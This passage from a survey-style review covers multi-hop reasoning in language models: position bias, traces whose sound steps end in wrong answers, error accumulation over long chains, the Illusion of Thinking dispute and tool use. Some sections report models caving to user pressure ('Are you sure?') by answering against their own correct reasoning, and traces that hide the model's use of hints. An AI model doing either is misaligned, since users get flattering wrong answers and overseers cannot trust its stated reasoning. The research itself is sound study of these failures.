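With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B wrote about six times as many tokens on NeoQA and matched or exceeded the 71.6% it had scored with the distractors removed. On MuSiQue, distractors still lowered its accuracy, even with the gold documents in the first block. Zhang, Meng and Collier report this in their appendix but present the NeoQA result as general. The correct hint also helped the model more in the later blocks than in the first, so some position bias probably remained.

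These prompts were short. Huang and colleagues say most of their own MuSiQue prompts had about 4,000 tokens or fewer, while many current models accept hundreds of thousands.

With 20 documents in the context, larger models now show little position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, varied the position of a single gold document among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2, and thinking mode made the scores of two DeepSeek models more even across positions. But *General Decision Models* (2026) found that in prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still used evidence in the middle least. Both studies used questions that need only one piece of evidence.

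Thinking mode doesn't always prevent position from affecting accuracy in longer prompts. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve a GSM8K problem placed among other text. When that text was 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100% with the target problem at the end and 96% with it in the middle. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, also in thinking mode, fell from 100% to 68%. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68% in a prompt of only 8,000 tokens. However, with so many unanswered problems in the prompt, a model may lose track of which one it should solve, which is a different mistake from overlooking a fact. Each score is also based on only 50 problems.

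The best evidence on two-hop questions in very long prompts comes from Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They scattered the two facts needed for each answer among thousands of unrelated sentences, in prompts of up to a million characters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length. But there were only ten different questions, and the distractors were not much like the needed facts, so the search was much easier than MuSiQue's.

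In a harder test, Banerjee and colleagues put the facts in book text and asked models to cite the lines they had used. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each of the two facts at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited one in 64.6% of cases and the other in 21.4%. The fact it cited less often was general knowledge, such as that a certain dish contains fish, so the model may have learned it in training and had no need to cite it. When only one fact was hidden, asking for citations raised accuracy by 9 to 19 points for the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models in prompts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. Making a model locate its own evidence may therefore bring some of the benefit of a hint.

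Searching for a few passages instead of supplying everything shortens the prompt, but the search can miss needed facts. In a search of 609 news articles, the ten best-matching passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

Even a model that finds all the evidence can fail to answer correctly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters got worse at solving problems as the prompt grew, even when they could retrieve the evidence. Combining facts also gets harder with more hops. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models with reasoning switched off, giving them all the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains. The models answered at least 94% of questions correctly up to three hops, but at six hops one scored 29% and the other two did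 no better than chance.

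## Correct steps, wrong answer: where the links in a reasoning trace break

A model can find all the evidence, combine it correctly and still give the wrong answer. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, asked Qwen3-8B which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. With the documents in its prompt, the model wrote five steps:

1. Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*.
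2. Jewison was born in 1926.
3. Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*.
4. Holofcener was born in 1960.
5. Jewison was born before Holofcener.

The documents support every step, and together the steps show that the answer is *Moonstruck*, but the model answered *Please Give*. A better search wouldn't have helped, because the model already had the facts it needed. Exact match scores this response zero, the same score it gives a response from a model that never found the birth dates.

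### Three links between question and answer

Chu and colleagues describe a reliable response as one in which three links hold:

- **Evidence to step:** the documents and the earlier steps support each step.
- **Question to trace:** the trace pursues what the question asks for.
- **Trace to answer:** the trace establishes the answer that the model submits.

They call a trace locally sound if every step that makes a claim has this support. They call a response globally sufficient if its trace works toward the right target and establishes the submitted answer.

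In symbols, a response y consists of a trace with steps s₁ to s_T and an answer a. Let ℓ(sₜ) be 1 if the documents and earlier steps support step sₜ, and 0 if they don't. Local soundness is the product over all the steps that make a claim, so a single unsupported step reduces it to zero:

L(y) = ℓ(s₁) · ℓ(s₂) · … · ℓ(s_T)

Let A(y) be 1 if the trace pursues the right target, and C(y) be 1 if it establishes the submitted answer. Global sufficiency is then

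G(y) = A(y) · C(y)

A response falls into the paper's "local-global gap" when L = 1 and G = 0. In the film example, L = 1, A = 1 and C = 0.

Global sufficiency doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because when judging C, the annotators took the trace's claims as given, even false ones. For example, a trace that contains a made-up birth date and the obvious conclusion from it is globally sufficient but not locally sound.

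### How often each link broke

The researchers began with 1,300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Screeners kept the 866 questions for which the supplied documents supported exactly one answer and that answer matched the dataset's. They rejected 345 of the 600 MuSiQue questions, which suggests that some of the MuSiQue errors reported in other studies come from the questions themselves. Across the three datasets, the usual reasons for rejection were a missing link in the evidence and ambiguous wording.

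Three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B, answered each question in numbered steps, with thinking mode off in the Qwen models. Two people judged each of the 2,598 responses, assessing the steps before they saw the answer. They disagreed on nearly a third of the responses, and another annotator settled those cases.

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every step supported, globally sufficient | 1,914 | 73.7% |
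| At least one unsupported step | 539 | 20.7% |
| Every step supported, but a different answer submitted | 69 | 2.7% |
| Every step supported, but the wrong target pursued | 51 | 2.0% |
| Every step supported, but the trace stopped short | 25 | 1.0% |

Chu and colleagues emphasize that 145 of the 313 globally insufficient responses, or 46%, were locally sound. But those 145 make up 5.6% of all responses, and unsupported steps were nearly four times as common. They account for 132 of the 484 wrong answers. The rest should all involve an unsupported step, because when the evidence allows only one answer, a sound trace that pursues the right target and establishes the submitted answer can't be wrong.

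By the same reasoning, about 200 of the 2,114 correct answers came with a defective trace, usually one with an unsupported step. In 42% of the unsupported steps, the model stated a fact that the documents didn't support. In another 27%, it misjudged what the documents contained. For example, it called the evidence insufficient when it was there, a mistake a model could easily make by missing a document.

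### What is known about larger models

The gap was less common in the larger Qwen model. An automatic evaluator that largely agreed with the human judges found 55 gap cases among Qwen3-8B's 866 responses and 25 among Qwen3-32B's. Both models are small by current standards. Studies of larger models measure related faults but don't count this failure.

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) labeled 1,080 responses from six reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the same three datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models made exactly the required hops, all correctly, about 80% of the time. On MuSiQue, the larger models generally did so only 45% to 65% of the time, and the benefit of size leveled off. The most persistent fault was extra hops to documents the question didn't require. Still, DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately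 even though many of its traces were imperfect, so extra hops don't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for mismatches between reasoning and answer in transcripts of AI safety tests. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 10% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about stages of a model's training, it flagged 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss. These rates aren't comparable with the 2.7% above, because Santano also counted reasoning that was confused or too thin to support the answer. Gemini's 26% may be partly due to missing text, since Google supplies only a summary of the model's reasoning.

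### Why fact-checking misses these failures

Chu and colleagues tested three programs that check claims against documents. RAGAS and VeriScore split a response into claims and report the share that the documents support. AlignScore rates how well the best-matching passage supports each step, then averages the ratings.

The film trace would score well on any such test. Even if a program counts the wrong answer as an unsupported claim, the other five of the six claims are supported. AlignScore, as the researchers used it, doesn't read the answer. A trace that leads toward the wrong target can get a perfect score because every claim in it may be true.

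They therefore added two judges without access to the documents. The alignment judge, a language model, compares the trace with the question to check whether it addresses what was asked. The closure judge, a model trained to recognize when one text implies another, checks whether the trace establishes the submitted answer. The table shows the percentage of failures each checker caught when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses.

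| Checker | Different answer submitted | Wrong target | Stopped short | All gap cases | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 8.7 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | 10.1 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 39.5 |
| AlignScore | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Alignment judge | 17.4 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 42.1 | 51.8 |
| Closure judge | 56.5 | 13.7 | 64.0 | 42.8 | 13.7 |

A checker that flagged responses at random would catch about 5% of the gap cases, so AlignScore was hardly better than chance. The new judges did much better, but each still missed more than half. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. The closure judge caught about 62 gap cases, but at the same threshold it could flag up to 95 reliable responses.

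A simpler check is to ask the model for its answer again. *TrAC* (2026) adds the words "The final answer is" after a finished trace and compares the model's new answer with its original one. In an invented example, the trace ends with x − 2 = 8 and the model returns 8. When asked again, it gives 10, which follows from the trace.

### Tracking what each step depends on

A long trace is easier to check if the checker knows which earlier steps each new step uses. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) have a language model list only the premises needed to verify each step. These links form a graph much like those used to represent MuSiQue questions. The model then checks each step's logic against its premises alone, so the rest of the trace doesn't distract it.

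The graph also separates new mistakes from inherited ones. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "accumulation error" for a step that follows correctly from a wrong premise, and a program can trace it to its source by following the arrows back. On four sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises. Checking steps against their premises was 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors than the usual method.

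In the film trace, step 5 depends on steps 2 and 4, and the answer depends on steps 1, 3 and 5. A checker that stops at step 5 finds nothing wrong. To catch the error, it has to treat the submitted answer as another step. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which has GPT-5 build similar graphs, numbers the question as step 0, so the graph can also show which steps draw on the question, but not whether the trace as a whole answers it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is unclear how well the method would work on questions over documents.

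### Training the links separately

Chu and colleagues also tried to prevent these failures with a training method called E-Closure, which changes one thing at a time and trains the model to change its output accordingly. Suppose the documents say that Ada wrote a certain novel and was born in Paris, France, and the question asks for the country where the novel's author was born.

| Link | What changes | What the model should now prefer |
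|---|---|---|
| Evidence to step | The documents give Berlin, Germany, as her birthplace | The step "Ada was born in Berlin, Germany" |
| Question to trace | The question asks for the city | A trace that leads to Paris |
| Trace to answer | The supplied trace leads to Germany | The answer "Germany" |

The model learns to imitate the correct response to the original question and to both edited versions. It also incurs a penalty if it doesn't prefer the right output strongly enough. Let u and z be the original input and output, u′ and z′ the changed ones, and ℓ(z | u) the average log probability of the tokens in z given u. For each link, training pushes two differences above 0.5:

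ℓ(z | u) − ℓ(z′ | u) and ℓ(z′ | u′) − ℓ(z | u′)

A model that always favors the same output can't satisfy both. Scoring the answer separately also matters, because a wrong name at the end of a long trace has little effect on an average over the whole response.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edited examples, and training used 2,566 source questions. The table compares the average results of E-Closure and simpler training across the three models and three datasets. Several of the averages come from the paper's separate results for each model and dataset.

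| Training | Correct answer | Locally sound | Globally sufficient | Both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 75.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Imitation of correct responses | 87.8% | 92.6% | 85.5% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| Imitation with edited examples | 88.7% | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 10.4% |
| The same, with preferences between whole responses | 90.5% | 92.9% | 84.9% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
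| E-Closure | 92.8% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

Simpler training made answers more accurate and steps better supported, but it nearly doubled the gap. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports a similar side effect in models that handle images and text, whose answers contradicted their reasoning more often after reinforcement learning.

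E-Closure avoided most of this increase, though its gap rate is slightly above that of the untrained models. That comparison slightly understates its benefit, because only locally sound traces can fall into the gap and training produced many more of them. Among locally sound traces, the share that failed fell from about 7.2% to 6.5%. But on MuSiQue, 12% to 19% of all E-Closure responses fell into the gap, more than before training for each model.

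The evaluator was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that wrote the edited examples. When people rechecked 90 responses per method, E-Closure still had the highest share of reliable traces, at 84.4%. But its lead over training with preferences between whole responses was only 3.3 points, which could be chance. The training and test questions also came from the same three datasets, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to other kinds of question.

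### When the answer should not follow the trace

Training on the trace-to-answer link can teach a model to follow its trace even when the trace is wrong. In the Ada example, E-Closure rewards "Germany", which matches the supplied trace, although the documents still support "France". On 286 development questions, the trained models preferred the answer that matched the supplied trace every time, even when the documents contradicted it.

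Reasoning models tend to rely too much on their traces. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason from documents in which one fact had been changed, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, then restored the original documents before the models answered. They also ran the test in reverse. When three models continued directly from their own thinking, they followed the current documents only 10% to 24% of the time. When a separate request gave them the trace first and the documents last, the range was 41% to 78%. For two of the three models, most of that difference came from the order of the trace and the documents.

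Size helped only a little. When continuing from their own thinking on HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B followed the documents 8.7% of the time and Qwen3-32B did so 21.4% of the time. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested only with separate requests, followed them 58.4% of the time. Telling a model to verify the trace didn't solve the problem, but letting it reason again usually did.

Under user pressure, a model can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models' answers over eight rounds without offering new evidence. In one case, after a user asked only "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the question again and correctly concluded C, but then answered D.

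When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its trace still reached the right one in about half of cases with thinking on, compared with 13% to 15% with thinking off. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates this mismatch, but the counts suggest that thinking mainly prevented switches in which the trace also failed to reach the right answer. On 700 general-knowledge questions, thinking reduced the number of switches from 179 to 67. Switches with a correct trace rose only from about 23 to 34, while those without one fell from about 156 to 33.

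On the same questions, forcing the answer to match the trace corrected 13% of the responses it changed or rechecked and harmed 56%, apparently because the trace also mentioned the user's wrong suggestion. A mismatch between trace and answer may therefore be more useful as a warning than as a guide to the right answer.

### A sound trace may not be a faithful one

Anyone with the documents can check whether a trace is sound. It is much harder to establish whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced its answer. A model might choose *Moonstruck* because of a remembered association, then write five correct steps that had no influence on its choice. That trace would be sound but unfaithful. If the model relied on a wrong birth date and wrote it down, the trace would be faithful but unsound.

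Reading a trace can't show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, so researchers test this by changing the prompt. In the version of the hint test that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they take questions a model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should show that. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that when Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025, the traces revealed the model's use of a hint in well under 20% of cases.

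The faithfulness of a trace seems to depend on the model's training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one type of hint. Task difficulty matters too. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to reach its answer, but a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on one. These findings are tentative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that attempts to validate faithfulness measures depend on particular tasks and may not generalize.

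On multi-hop questions, the answer often depends on the trace. When Li, Shi and Li removed the trace before Qwen3-4B answered HotpotQA questions, 44.8% of its answers changed, compared with 24.0% when they removed all the documents. But most of the trace's value was in its last line. The two models they tested this way scored within two points of their full-trace results when given only that line. The model may simply be copying its answer from the last line, so this dependence doesn't show that the earlier steps produced the answer.

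## Adding more steps: how accuracy falls as chains lengthen

One wrong step can spoil a whole trace, so a longer chain gives a model more chances to fail. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ, the same arithmetic that Trivedi and colleagues applied to hops. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 50 steps correctly about 61% of the time, but at 95% this falls to about 8%.

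Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest chain a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

n ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

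An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable chain ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The second assumption no longer holds if steps are checked and redone. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps, a check catches four out of five mistakes without rejecting any correct steps, and the model redoes each rejected step until it passes. Only about 1% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises from 8% to about 59%.

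It is less clear how often models recover from errors in practice. Their written reflection rarely changes the answer, but Hu and colleagues also cite work in which reasoning models outperformed ordinary ones mainly by trying more varied solution paths, while more accurate steps contributed little. If so, pⁿ underestimates their accuracy on problems that allow a second attempt.

### Why the error rate doesn't stay constant

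Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without written steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns did decline as the task went on.

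To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on turn 1 even when the whole history was correct, so the length of the context caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added wrong answers to the history. Models with more than 200 billion weights lost almost no accuracy with a long correct history, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

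Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context, or that the model works out each turn from scratch because the program removes its earlier reasoning.

They also gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle at most six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The test is somewhat forgiving, because a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't need one subtotal to find the next number.

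### Multiplication and the limits of transformers

Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four single-digit products. Multiplying a three-digit number by an eight-digit one uses the same method but takes 24 products, along with more carrying and adding, and models do much worse on it.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues studied how accuracy falls as chains lengthen, using multiplication and other tasks that combine many simple operations. Later papers take two different explanations from that work. One is that errors in single steps accumulate, and the other is that transformers lack the expressive power to combine functions in this way. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) dispute the second explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, pointing out that writing a chain of thought provably increases what a transformer can compute.

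Raju and Netrapalli tested three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included multiplication and another problem from *Faith and Fate*, choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. For the list problem, they supplied the algorithm, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still fell with length on every task, but it stayed close to 100% on short problems and then dropped, rather than following pⁿ.

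Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism through which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. They propose that it gives a little weight to the wrong tokens at every step. These small errors do no harm until their total crosses a threshold, at which point the model writes a wrong token. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

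accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 92% at length 20 and 33% at length 50. A constant error rate that also gave 33% at length 50 would already have lowered accuracy to 80% at length 10.

The formula fitted most of the results well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula fitted again when the prompt forced the model to follow one method, so the model had probably been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. A good fit doesn't prove that the explanation is right, since a different assumption about how quickly the errors grow worked about as well. A change to the multiplication prompt gave better evidence. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place by writing the numbers as polynomials, and it then outperformed the stronger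 Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt. Losing track of which digit is which must therefore be part of the problem.

### The mistakes that become more common

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for the exact places where long chains go wrong. They chose seven tasks that can grow longer while the skill stays the same:

- tracking a two-way state, such as heads or tails, through a list of actions (the parity task)
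- joining the last letters of words
- multiplying long numbers
- adding and subtracting many numbers
- two programming exercises from the website LeetCode
- counting objects.

They tested four open-weight models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. For each task, they sorted the first mistake in each failed chain into five to ten types. One or two types usually accounted for most of the failures, and these became more common as the problems grew, while the rest changed little. In the parity task with 50 actions, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name, so the model mostly failed by losing its place in the list and much less often by misapplying the rule.

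Li and colleagues then looked inside the models at the tokens where these mistakes occurred. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads in total. The researchers switched off one head at a time to measure how much each contributed to a right or wrong token.

The study found two main groups of attention heads. "Answer-writing" heads, mostly in the later layers, pass a candidate answer to the output. The same heads largely did this whether the model was right or wrong, and when it was wrong, the correct name was still among their top candidates. "Processing" heads, mostly in earlier layers, determine which candidate is favored. The processing heads behind correct answers were almost entirely different from those behind errors. The right answer was therefore often present in the network, but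 a wrong one was favored. On the parity errors, switching off a single error-producing head could raise the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6.

Li and colleagues turned this into a correction method that works while the model writes:

1. A program monitors how uncertain the model is about each token.
2. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, a small trained model selects three heads from a list of eight to ten known to cause errors.
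3. The program switches off each of the three in turn and takes a majority vote on the next token.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks. In the last column, the researchers told the program exactly where the errors were.

| Model | No correction | Automatic correction | Errors located perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
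| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The gain of 6.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B was the largest of the four. The last column is an upper limit, because locating errors perfectly requires knowing the correct solution. Even at that limit, Qwen2.5-7B got 39% of the problems wrong. Llama 3 8B scored zero on multiplication with or without the correction. Competition between heads can explain a failure only when the right answer is present somewhere in the model and can be recovered.

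The small model that selects the heads was trained on errors from five of the seven tasks. On the other two, Qwen2.5-7B still gained four to five points, but Llama 3 8B lost a point on one. Each task had only 100 test problems. The failures also depend heavily on the model. Qwen3-8B solved 98.7% of the parity problems without any help.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without thinking, along with OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles they could make larger:

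- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** make n red and n blue checkers change places along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
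- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell almost to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

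The collapse on Tower of Hanoi looks more sudden than it is, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A steady error rate of 1% per move would give 73% success with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. Accumulating errors could therefore produce much of the curve without any change in how the model reasons. They don't explain River Crossing as easily, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about four moves, even on a puzzle that takes only 11, though it could make around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. In Tower of Hanoi, it also failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which would be unexpected if the error rate were constant.

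*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised the best-known objections. Lawsen wrote the comment largely with Claude Opus and later said it was meant as satire, in a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*. But its strongest point was correct that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the experiment had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

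Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. Some models did write that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and they tested whether a model can state a well-known algorithm, not whether it can carry out 32,767 moves.

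In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They also answered the objection about length by showing that the first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40 of the required 255. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token, so random sampling was not the main cause.

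Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they had the model solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time and gave it the current position at each stage. It still began to struggle at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without progress.

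The results on River Crossing changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. With a boat for four, the model reliably took 100 pairs across, which requires up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are safe. Each setting had only ten trials, but the contrast is large enough to show that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a long puzzle can be easy if the same safe routine can be repeated.

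Raju and Netrapalli also used Tower of Hanoi. They gave the disks random labels to rule out memorized solutions, supplied a simple rule for each move and asked for only the first c moves. Accuracy still fell sharply as c increased, following their curve for accumulating errors. Like the Apple experiment, this suggests that supplying the algorithm isn't enough. But the models could follow the rule for a while before making a mistake, so "collapse of reasoning" is a misleading description for this puzzle. River Crossing with a small boat is better evidence that models have trouble planning.

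The point at which models fail has moved since then. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them up to level five or six, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models usually failed between levels one and three. Models got furthest on Tower of Hanoi and failed earlier on puzzles with many constraints or possible moves.

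With enough error control around it, a model can solve even a very large Tower of Hanoi puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed one requiring more than a million moves without a mistake. A model with no way to recover from errors would need an error rate below one in a million per move to have an even chance of doing the same.

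### When to hand the work to a program

A computer program can track a puzzle's state without any of these errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how much that helps. In the main task, a model must put up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbors. On problems that need more than 20 swaps, twelve models solved 17% to 42% with a chain of thought alone and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver. Most of the errors that remained with the solver came from formatting or copying.

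Encouraging the models to reason longer raised accuracy by only about one point, while telling them how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised it by four to seven points.

Guo and colleagues describe the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% plus another 0.1 points for each step already taken, which gives

accuracy ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d(d + 1))

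for a problem that needs d swaps. This comes to 78% at 10 swaps and 34% at 30, matching the measured scores, although the researchers chose the two error rates to fit those data. They call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the "deterministic horizon". It was between 19 and 31 steps for the models they tested.

The solver did better at every depth, so the horizon does not mark where a tool starts to do better. The horizon also depends on the accuracy a user requires. If that is 95%, GPT-4o's horizon shrinks from 22 steps to between two and three. For short problems where an occasional mistake is harmless, the gain in accuracy may still not justify the effort of calling a tool.

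The comparison favors the tool because the solver finds the whole solution, taking over the search as well as the record-keeping, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain from a tool that only kept track of the current order. Guo and colleagues also argue that transformers have an architectural ceiling on such tasks, but much of their evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, which gained only 0.9 points from training on 5,000 examples. Such limits vary widely with the task and the model, and GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps on the running total.

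*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to write its own program. A hidden formula combines many terms, each depending on a few yes-or-no variables. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output. It has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that contribution and identify the next term from what is left. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

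| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Long chains of thought still break down on this task in both 2026 models, even at high reasoning effort. The calculation takes many more steps than there are terms. On average, half of the known terms affect each example, so using all 32 examples with 255 terms means working out about 4,000 contributions.

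Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from writing the program or from running it. They let two smaller Qwen3 models solve one step with code, then asked for the next term with the successful program still in view but no way to run it. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. As in the GSM8K experiment by Sprague and colleagues, a correct plan helped little without a reliable way to carry it out.

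A program can take over only the steps that someone can specify exactly. Sinha and colleagues note that much reasoning is too fuzzy for that, and that the model must still be reliable enough to call the right tool. For example, code can compare two birth dates, but the model still has to judge whether a paragraph is about the right director.

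## Text classification: where extra reasoning gains little or does harm

In text classification, a model reads a text and picks one label from a fixed list. Judging whether a paragraph is about the right director is a small example. The survey of 110 papers found little benefit from chain of thought on such tasks, but it left out voting and tree search.

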